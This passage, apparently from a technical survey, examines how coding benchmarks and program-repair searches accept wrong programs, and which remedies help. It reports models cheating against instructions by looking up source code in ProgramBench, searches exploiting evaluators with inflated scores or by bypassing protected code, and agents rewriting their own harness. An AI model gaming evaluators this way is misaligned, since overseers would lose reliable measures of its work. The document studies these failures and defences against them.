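The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%):

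- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so a correct patch with a different function name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked behaviour that the description left out. The human fix for one SymPy task had resolved three issues. The description covered only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
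- The other seven tasks had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where unfair tests are most likely. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Even this minimum exceeds Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate, reported in its *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, now labels it "Flawed".

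Unfair tests distort scores more when a model has seen the answer, because having memorized the original fix can help it more than solving the problem well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of tasks or human fixes from memory.

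### What did the benchmark's users do next?

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with larger changes in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organization, also publishes SWE-bench Pro results for leading models. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS first reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 to check its own setup. Martinez and Franch show an earlier switch between benchmarks, with new entries moving from SWE-bench Lite to Verified during 2025.

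SWE-bench Pro has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a second audit published in July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, the audit covered the 731 public tasks and found four main types of problem, including overly strict tests. At 30%, about 220 of those tasks would be broken.

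Yu, Cao and colleagues had already shown in March that SWE-bench Pro also accepts wrong patches. They strengthened the tests for 150 of its tasks, and the average score on those tasks fell by 16.5 points. They chose only from tasks that at least one system had solved, so the fall on the whole benchmark would be smaller. The result also shows that harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests. The leading system on SWE-bench Pro solved only 46% of the tasks, compared with 79% on Verified, yet both benchmarks had similar gaps.

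### A benchmark that measured its own tests

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both errors from the start. A model receives a working program and its user documentation, but not its source code, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg.

A language model agent wrote the tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording what it did. The benchmark has 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task.

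This design makes the tests less likely to reject a correct program. They check only what a user could observe, so a new program can use any structure or programming language. The model can also run the original program to find out how the new one should behave in any situation. An audit found no tests that used undocumented options.

To find out whether the tests would reject wrong programs, the researchers measured coverage and tried the tests on a dummy program.

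| Measure | ProgramBench's tests | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average line coverage, 100 projects | 79.7% | 56.8% for the developers' own tests |
| Average line coverage, 12 projects with tests of the whole program | 62.2% | 66.1% for the developers' tests of the whole program |
| Tests that a dummy program passes | 3.7% | 18.5% without automatic checks for weak tests |

The comparison with the 12 projects is fairer because it compares tests of the same kind. In six of them, ProgramBench's tests covered at least as much code as the developers' tests. Yang and colleagues' table shows that coverage fell more than ten percentage points short of the developers' tests in four projects, although they write that it was within ten points in all but two. The largest shortfall was in the typesetting program Typst, where ProgramBench's tests covered 65.7% of the code and the developers' tests covered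 85.1%.

Running the tests on a dummy program is a weak check of their quality. The researchers removed every test that the dummy passed before using the suites, so it fails every test that remains. But any program that earns a high score will be far better than a dummy. Trying the tests on nearly correct programs, as the SWE-ABS study did, would better show whether they catch the mistakes that strong models make.

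A program can pass every test and still be wrong, so the share of tasks on which a model passes every test is an upper bound on the share it solves correctly. This has had little effect on the main result so far, because none of the nine models passed every test on any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The gap between passing and correct programs will matter once models start passing every test. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use.

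A program can pass for reasons unrelated to the tests. In a separate experiment, four models had internet access but were told not to cheat. Nine language model judges reviewed each model's actions and found, by majority vote, that the three stronger models had cheated on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on about half the tasks for these models, so the true rates are uncertain. Models in the main experiment had no internet access.

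### Would the developers accept the patch?

A passing patch can also be correct and still not be good enough for the project. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it adds it to the project.)

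The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-generated patches. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejection rate for patches that passed the tests at between half and two-thirds, depending on the model.

Maintainers don't always agree, and they might reject a human patch that the project had accepted. METR therefore had them also review human-written patches and adjusted the results for this. According to daily.dev's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, the share of AI patches that maintainers would accept was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Their reasons for rejecting patches included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and failure to fix the issue.

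Only some of these reasons involve errors that the tests missed. A patch with confusing variable names can be correct on every input, so the share that maintainers reject will be higher than the share that is wrong. This may explain why METR's figure of about one-half is well above the 11% to 20% found in the studies of correctness, although METR also covered only three projects and older systems.

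The maintainers also judged only first attempts. A human developer would normally revise a rejected patch and resubmit it, but the systems had no chance to respond to feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim the results show a fundamental limit on what the systems can do.

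## What reduces the failures, and at what cost?

Programs fail less often outside their tests when the search uses new test inputs and has a reliable way to judge the outputs. Software can generate thousands of inputs, but a person, a specification or an older program is usually needed to determine whether the outputs are correct. Most remedies also slow the search or make it reject some good programs.

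### Generated tests and the oracle problem

Generating more tests helps when results are checked on too few inputs, the gap that is hardest to notice. But the Java tool EvoSuite, for example, can't determine the right output for a new input, so it records the program's current output and checks that future versions produce the same one, even if that output is wrong.

If the program has a bug, some of these expectations are wrong. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a function that should add two numbers but subtracts them when the first is 10. A test generated from it for the inputs 5 and 5 expects 10, which is right. A test for 10 and 8 expects 2, so a repair that passes this test has to keep the bug. The repair tool can't tell which test is wrong without the right answers, which is the oracle problem again.

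Yu and colleagues tried to work around this on 224 bugs from four Java projects in Defects4J. They used two repair tools and treated the generated tests as fallible in both cases:

- jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, searched for two hours and collected every plausible patch it found. The researchers then chose the patch that failed the fewest generated tests.
- Nopol repairs conditions with a constraint solver. The researchers gave it the generated tests one at a time and dropped any test that left Nopol unable to find a patch in the time allowed.

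jGenProg had originally found plausible patches for 27 bugs, and five of these patches were correct. The generated tests changed 21 of the 22 wrong patches in at least some runs, but every replacement was also wrong. Only one of the five correct patches stayed correct in all 30 runs. For one bug, 13 runs chose a wrong patch that failed none of the generated tests. The rule favours patches that change little, and a patch that leaves part of a bug in place changes less than a full repair. Chance may explain some of the other losses, because jGenProg is random and sometimes found no patch at all.

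Nopol had found plausible patches for 42 bugs. Across all runs, 702 of its 1,220 new patches differed from the originals, but only one wrong patch became correct. In that bug, the condition `fa * fb >= 0.0` should have used `>`. Nopol's first patch put this condition inside another, `fa * fb < 0.0`. No number meets both conditions, so the patch in effect deleted the code inside. With the generated tests, Nopol changed the outer condition to `fa * fb != 0.0` in 21 of 30 runs. Together, the two conditions then mean `fa * fb > 0.0`, which is correct.

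The revised study, *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018), explains the poor results by distinguishing two kinds of overfitting. An overfitted patch can break something that used to work or leave part of the bug unfixed.

| Fault in Nopol's original patch | Bugs with this fault | Less of it with generated tests | More of it with generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks working behaviour | 19 | 16 | 2 (one had none before) |
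| Leaves part of the bug unfixed | 13 | 2 | 2 |

The generated tests protect working behaviour because the program's current output is correct in those cases. They can't help with the rest of the bug, where the current output is wrong.

The tests also missed many faults. For 14 of the 42 bugs, Yu and colleagues read Nopol's patch and judged it wrong, although no generated test failed. But generated tests exposed faults in three patches that earlier researchers had read and called correct, so reading isn't fully reliable either.

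Nopol took about a minute to produce most of its original patches. With the generated tests, it took an hour or less for 28 of the 42 bugs, more than ten hours for three, and about a day for the slowest.

Tests do better when their expected answers are reliable. The tests that Qi and colleagues wrote by hand stopped all of GenProg's wrong patches. SWE-ABS could check its new tests against a human fix, but a developer who needs an automatic repair has no such fix.

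### Tests that evolve with the programs

Co-evolution searches for tests that the current candidate programs fail, whereas EvoSuite generates tests without reference to the wrong programs a search will produce. Co-evolution keeps one population of programs and one of tests. A program scores well by passing the tests, and a test scores well by making programs fail.

Danny Hillis used this idea in 1990 to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put numbers in order. Silva and Perera (2026), in *BACE*, credit him with showing that tests aimed at the current candidates can help a search escape a dead end. Sorting was convenient because a computer can easily check whether numbers are in order.

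Arcuri and Yao applied co-evolution to bug fixing in 2008. They assumed that the program had a formal specification, which let them judge its output on any input. In *Evolutionary Testing for Program Repair*, Ruan, Nguyen and colleagues point out that real projects often have no such specification. Their tool, EvoRepair, relies on bug reports instead. The researchers read the reports and wrote checks by hand, such as a rule that a result must be finite and not negative. They managed this for 39 of 59 bugs. Of the other 20, 14 had reports with too little information and six had no report.

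A simplified version of a real bug illustrates the process. A function takes two numbers, p and d, and returns `d / (d - 2)` as the starting point for a statistical calculation. The result is infinite when d is 2 and negative when d is 1, and both are wrong. The search starts with one failing test, in which p is 0.49 and d is 2.

| Patch | New test that rejects it |
|---|---|
| Use the formula only if p is above 0.5, otherwise return 0 | p = 0.6, d = 2 |
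| Return `d / (d - 1)` | p = 0.49, d = 1 |
| Use the formula unless d is 2, then return 1 | p = 0.49, d = 1 |
| Use the formula only if d is above 2, otherwise return 1 | None |

EvoRepair keeps the rejected patches and builds new ones from them. Here, the third patch needed only a change from "unless d is 2" to "only if d is above 2".

Over ten runs on each of the 39 bugs, EvoRepair found about 14,500 plausible patches, and its new tests rejected 69% of them. It correctly fixed eight bugs, compared with seven for ARJA, the best of the other tools. The larger benefit was that developers had fewer patches to read, since EvoRepair kept at most 20 per bug while ARJA produced more than 200 on average. But EvoRepair found plausible patches for 33 bugs and never found a correct one for 25 of them. It was also the only tool that had the hand-written checks, so it's unclear from this comparison how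 much of its advantage came from co-evolution.

*Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (Zhang, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2023) describes FuzzRepair, a tool that tests patches with checks that nobody has to write. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to see whether it fails. FuzzRepair alternates between altering patches and altering inputs. It rejects a patch if the patched program crashes, or if it behaves differently from the original program on an input that the original handled without crashing.

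Zhang and colleagues tested FuzzRepair on 43 security vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. It found plausible patches for all 41 that they could reproduce, each within an hour, while the next best tool did so for 35. On average, it rejected 777 patches per vulnerability because of crashes and 2,237 because of other differences from the original program. Checking only for crashes can miss many wrong patches. For four vulnerabilities in a collection of basic Linux commands, crashes exposed no wrong patches, while comparison with the original program exposed between 286 and 36,549 per vulnerability. Plausible patches may still be wrong, and the researchers accept that overfitting can't be eliminated without a precise specification.

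### What if the new tests are wrong?

A language model can write tests from a task description and supply the expected answers itself, but some of those answers will be wrong. A wrong test lowers the score of correct programs and raises the score of programs that make the same mistake, so the search produces more programs with that mistake. AgentCoder, a system that assumes its generated tests are correct, solved 52.1% of a set of programming problems with the model GPT-OSS-120b. The same model solved 57.5% when asked once, without any tests.

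BACE co-evolves programs and tests but treats neither as certainly right. It gives each one a probability of being correct, initially 20%. The only exceptions are the one to three examples in the problem statement, which serve as anchors and always count as correct. Each round updates the probabilities in three steps:

1. BACE runs every program on the anchors. A program that fails an anchor drops to zero.
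2. It runs the programs on the generated tests. A test becomes more credible if credible programs pass it, and less credible if they fail it.
3. It updates the programs again using the generated tests, with more weight on the tests that were credible at the start of the round.

The table shows how much one result changes a program's probability from a starting value of 20%. It uses the paper's settings and applies each update at full strength, although BACE can also apply updates more gradually.

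| Test | If the program passes | If the program fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 56% | 0% |
| Generated test with a 90% chance of being right | 53% | 3% |
| Generated test with a 20% chance of being right | 23% | 19% |

A doubtful test therefore has little influence, and a single wrong test is unlikely to eliminate a correct program.

On 80 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, BACE solved 72.5% with GPT-OSS-120b, compared with 67.5% for CodeSIM, the strongest system that doesn't generate tests. It also led by 2.5 and 5.4 percentage points with two other models. Silva and Perera then measured the contribution of each part on the 37 hardest problems:

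| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One answer from the model | 26.1% |
| Evolving programs with the anchors only | 41.4% |
| Also using a fixed set of generated tests | 44.1% |
| Also evolving the tests | 49.6% |

Most of the gain came from evolving the programs against the anchors. Evolving the tests as well added 5.5 points, or about two problems. Scores varied by about that much between the three runs, so chance could explain this additional gain.

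Anchors are themselves a small test suite, so an incorrect program can pass them all. If the three original median tests were anchors, `return b` would pass them, and its estimated probability of being correct would rise from 20% to 97%. Suppose the model then wrote a correct new test that expects 2 for (2,1,3), which `return b` fails. If `return b` were the only program in the population, the test's estimated probability of being correct would fall from 20% to below 1%.

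A real population would probably also contain correct median functions, which would support the test. Silva and Perera argue that correct programs agree more easily than wrong ones, because there are many more ways to be wrong. That is reasonable when mistakes are independent, but it doesn't cover a model that misreads the task the same way every time. *Verification Trap* showed that extra tests help little when they share a false premise.

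### Counterexample-guided synthesis

With a complete specification, a search can prove that a program meets it, as well as look for tests that expose faults. In counterexample-guided synthesis, one part of the system proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, and a verifier looks for any input on which the program breaks the specification. If the verifier finds such a counterexample, the system adds it to the examples and repeats the loop. If the verifier proves that none exists, the loop ends.

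The median of three numbers has a short specification: at least two of the inputs are less than or equal to the answer, and at least two are greater than or equal to it. Only the median meets both conditions. Starting from the three original tests, the loop might run like this:

| Round | Program that fits every example so far | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `b` | (2,1,3) gives 1 instead of 2 |
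| 2 | `max(b, min(a,c))` | (1,3,2) gives 3 instead of 2 |
| 3 | `min(max(b, min(a,c)), max(a,c))` | None |

The second program raises `b` when `b` is the smallest number but does nothing when it is the largest. The third handles both cases and is correct. Two new examples were enough because each ruled out the program the search was about to return.

Verification is easy here because these programs only compare their inputs and return one of them, so only the order of the inputs matters. Three numbers can be ordered in 13 ways, counting ties, and the verifier can test one input for each. Most programs have far too many cases for this, so the verifier has to use a constraint solver, which may run out of time.

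Angelix, the constraint-based repair tool described earlier, uses a similar loop but takes its counterexamples only from the existing test suite. A program that passes all those tests may still fail on other inputs, and the same is true of programs produced by co-evolution.

### Checks that need no stored answers

#### Comparing two programs

Differential testing uses an older program's outputs as the expected results. It suits genetic improvement well, because a faster version of a program should give the same results as the original. The tester needs only new inputs and the time to run both versions on them.

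Repair is harder because the new version is supposed to behave differently on some inputs. FuzzRepair treats the original as correct whenever it doesn't crash, which is often reasonable for a security hole that causes crashes. But if the original also returns wrong answers without crashing, a patch that corrects them looks like one that introduces errors. Differential testing also misses any fault that both versions share.

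A search for an entirely new program has no original to check candidates against, but it can compare two candidates with each other. If only one answer is allowed and their outputs differ, at least one candidate is wrong, and someone has to decide which.

#### Testing general rules

A property-based test replaces individual expected answers with a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool checks the rule on many random inputs. For the median, one such rule is that reordering the inputs doesn't change the answer. The program `return b` breaks this rule on almost any three different numbers.

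A function that returns the largest number always follows the rule. The tester can exclude it by also requiring that at least two inputs are greater than or equal to the answer, but a function that returns the smallest number passes both checks. To exclude that function, the tester needs the other half of the specification, which is that at least two inputs are less than or equal to the answer. Leaving out a rule has the same effect as leaving out a test, except that one missing rule can affect a whole class of inputs.

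Random inputs can also miss rare cases, and people have to think of the rules. EvoRepair's hand-written checks were rules of this kind, and the researchers couldn't write one for a third of the bugs they considered.

#### Proof

A formal proof shows that a program meets its specification on every valid input, so the number and choice of tests no longer matter. But the proof covers only what the specification includes. If a sorting specification required only that the output be in order, GenProg's program that always returns an empty list could be proved correct. The slow median function from the first section also meets its specification, which doesn't limit running time.

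A proof also depends on assumptions about how the computer behaves. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a well-known fault in binary search. The program finds the middle of a range with `(lo + hi) / 2`, but if `lo` and `hi` are large enough, their sum exceeds the largest number the computer can store in that format. A proof that treated whole numbers as unlimited would not reveal this fault. The version `lo + (hi - lo) / 2` avoids it.

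Writing a full specification can take as much work as writing the program. A specification is most worthwhile for small pieces of code with a clear purpose, where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### How often can a developer use held-out tests?

Held-out tests lose some of their value each time a developer acts on their results. Suppose a developer runs the program found by a search on 100 held-out tests and, if any test fails, repeats the search with a different random seed. If every search returns a program that is wrong on 3% of inputs, each program has a less than 5% chance of passing all 100 tests. After 20 independent searches, the chance that at least one program has passed is 62%. Because the developer used the held-out tests to choose that program, they no longer provide independent evidence about it.

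The developer wants at most a 5% risk of accepting a program that is wrong on more than 3% of inputs. The error bound from the earlier section gives the number of additional tests this would require.

| Use of the held-out tests | Programs that could result | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check one finished program | 1 | 100 |
| Restart up to 19 times until a program passes | 20 | 200 |
| Use each of 20 pass-or-fail results to decide what to try next | Up to 1,048,576 | 562 |

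In the last case, each result has two possible values, so 20 results can lead the search to any of 2^20 different programs. Telling the developer which tests failed reveals more information, so it requires more tests. AIChilles also stopped being independent for this reason once it was used to guide a search.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to limit the damage in 2015, called the reusable holdout. They designed it for data analysis, but it can also work with the share of tests that a program passes:

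1. The method calculates the program's score on the search tests and on the held-out tests.
2. If the two scores are close, it reports only the search score. The developer learns that the score carries over, but no details of the held-out tests.
3. If the scores differ by more than a set amount, it reports the held-out score with a little random noise, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, the developer needs new held-out tests.

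The method also adds noise to the comparison in the second step, so that a series of carefully chosen programs can't reveal the exact held-out scores. The number of held-out tests needed grows slowly with the number of questions, as long as few of the answers reveal overfitting.

The noise makes the method unsuitable for finding rare faults. If the noise shifts scores by two percentage points, a program that fails on 1% of inputs looks the same as one that never fails. The guarantee also assumes that the held-out tests are a random sample of the inputs that matter, and the method can't correct a wrong oracle.

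### Tests for agents that rewrite their own code

Some coding agents now improve their own harness, the software that sends prompts to the language model, interprets the replies and carries out commands. If a rewrite damages the harness, every later rewrite starts from the damaged version.

*Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether generated suites can stop such damage. In its method, TeSearch, a language model writes test suites for the current code. TeSearch scores each suite by multiplying its line coverage by its mutation score, and keeps the best suites of each size. Small suites are useful because they have to run on every rewrite and a model has to read their failures. The final suite is measured on different mutants from those that guide the search, so it isn't scored on the same faults used to select it.

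For the main experiment, GPT-5.4 rewrote eight parts of an open-source harness. The researchers told it whether each rewrite should preserve or change the code's behaviour. Two people then checked the results, which left 217 rewrites that changed behaviour and 253 that didn't.

| | The project's own tests | TeSearch's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-changing rewrites rejected | 25.3% | 59.9% |
| Harmless rewrites rejected | 0% | 4.0% |
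| Average time per decision | 5.9 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

The project's tests accepted 415 rewrites, 39% of which changed behaviour, while TeSearch's tests accepted 330, 26% of which changed behaviour. This is a large improvement, and TeSearch's tests accepted only ten fewer harmless rewrites. But detection varied from 41% for one part of the harness to 95% for another.

Damaging changes would still get through in a repeated search. If each behaviour-changing rewrite has a 40% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five passes is 92%. Cheng and colleagues tested single decisions, so their experiment doesn't show how a harness would change over a long series of rewrites.

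TeSearch's tests, like EvoSuite's, treat current behaviour as correct. The experiment counted every rejected change in behaviour as a success. But an agent that is supposed to improve will sometimes need to change its behaviour, and such a suite could reject bug fixes as well as harmful changes.

### Limits on the search

#### Small edits

If a language model can change only a few lines at a time, it has fewer chances to remove something by accident, and a reviewer has less to read. This may be why Cheng, Liu and colleagues saw fewer exploits with small edits than with whole-file rewrites.

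Small edits can still do serious damage, as GenProg's deletions and the evolved cache showed. Limiting edit size can also keep a search from finding a better algorithm that needs several changes at once.

#### Protected code

A user can also forbid changes to parts of a program, as AlphaEvolve allows. In the delivery company's `route` function, protecting the loop that checks addresses would stop the search from deleting it to save time.

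Protection works only if the rest of the program can't bypass it. An edit that adds `return shortest_order(stops)` before the protected loop leaves the loop in place but stops it from running. The custom list with a false length also caused a wrong result in an evaluator that the search couldn't edit. The evaluator is safer if it runs as a separate process and accepts only plain data, such as numbers, from the candidate.

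Protecting code also prevents the search from changing it when it needs to change. For example, a search that couldn't alter SIMCoV's boundary checks would never have led the researchers to their faster version.

#### A second reviewer

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe Vesper, a system in which a second language model agent reads each scored candidate and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper doesn't build new candidates from programs that this agent flags.

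The test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634. Without the reviewer, the stronger of two models produced programs with reported scores above ten billion.

Each search had a budget of 40 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes), including those the reviewer read. In half the searches, the agents could also look up the history of earlier attempts. The table gives the average number of candidates over two runs and the best valid score from either run.

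| Model | Access to history | Candidates without reviewer | Candidates with reviewer | Flagged | Best score without reviewer | Best score with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 742 | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63599 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | 101 | 0% | 2.63586 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 90 | 87 | 0% | 2.63598 | 2.61232 |

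With the stronger model, the reviewer reduced the number of candidates by about a quarter. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the reviewer improved this model's results, but in their table the best valid score with the reviewer is the same in one setting and lower in the other. They attribute the smaller model's lower scores to the resources that reviewing uses. But the reviewer reduced that model's candidates by only 3% to 8%, and there were only two runs, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

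The researchers excluded scores above 3 from the runs without a reviewer, and the remaining results were at least as good as those from runs with a reviewer. This limit is possible because people know roughly what a good answer looks like. It wouldn't catch a false score of 2.7, which would still be a record. A program that checked the circles for overlaps and added up the radii itself would be a better safeguard for this problem. A reviewer is more useful when nobody can write such an exact check.

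The study gives no error rate for the reviewer. If 8% of 450 candidates were exploits, a reviewer that caught nine in ten would still miss three or four. Any one of those could have the highest score and be the program the search returns.

#### Preferring patches that look human

Prophet limits what the search returns by testing the most promising patches first and returning one that passes. It scores each candidate with a statistical model that has learned from human developers' successful patches which kinds of change tend to be correct in which kinds of surrounding code.

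This can distinguish between two patches that pass the same tests, and it needs no new oracle. It did better than SPR's hand-written rules on the bugs outside php.

The ranking doesn't reject any patches, so a wrong patch that resembles human-written ones can still come first, as often happened in Prophet's largest search space. A correct but unusual patch may rank so low that the search runs out of time before testing it. In the FuzzRepair comparison, Prophet tested about seven patch templates per second and found plausible patches for only 11 of the 43 vulnerabilities within an hour. FuzzRepair, which avoids recompiling the program for each patch, tested about 240 patches per second.
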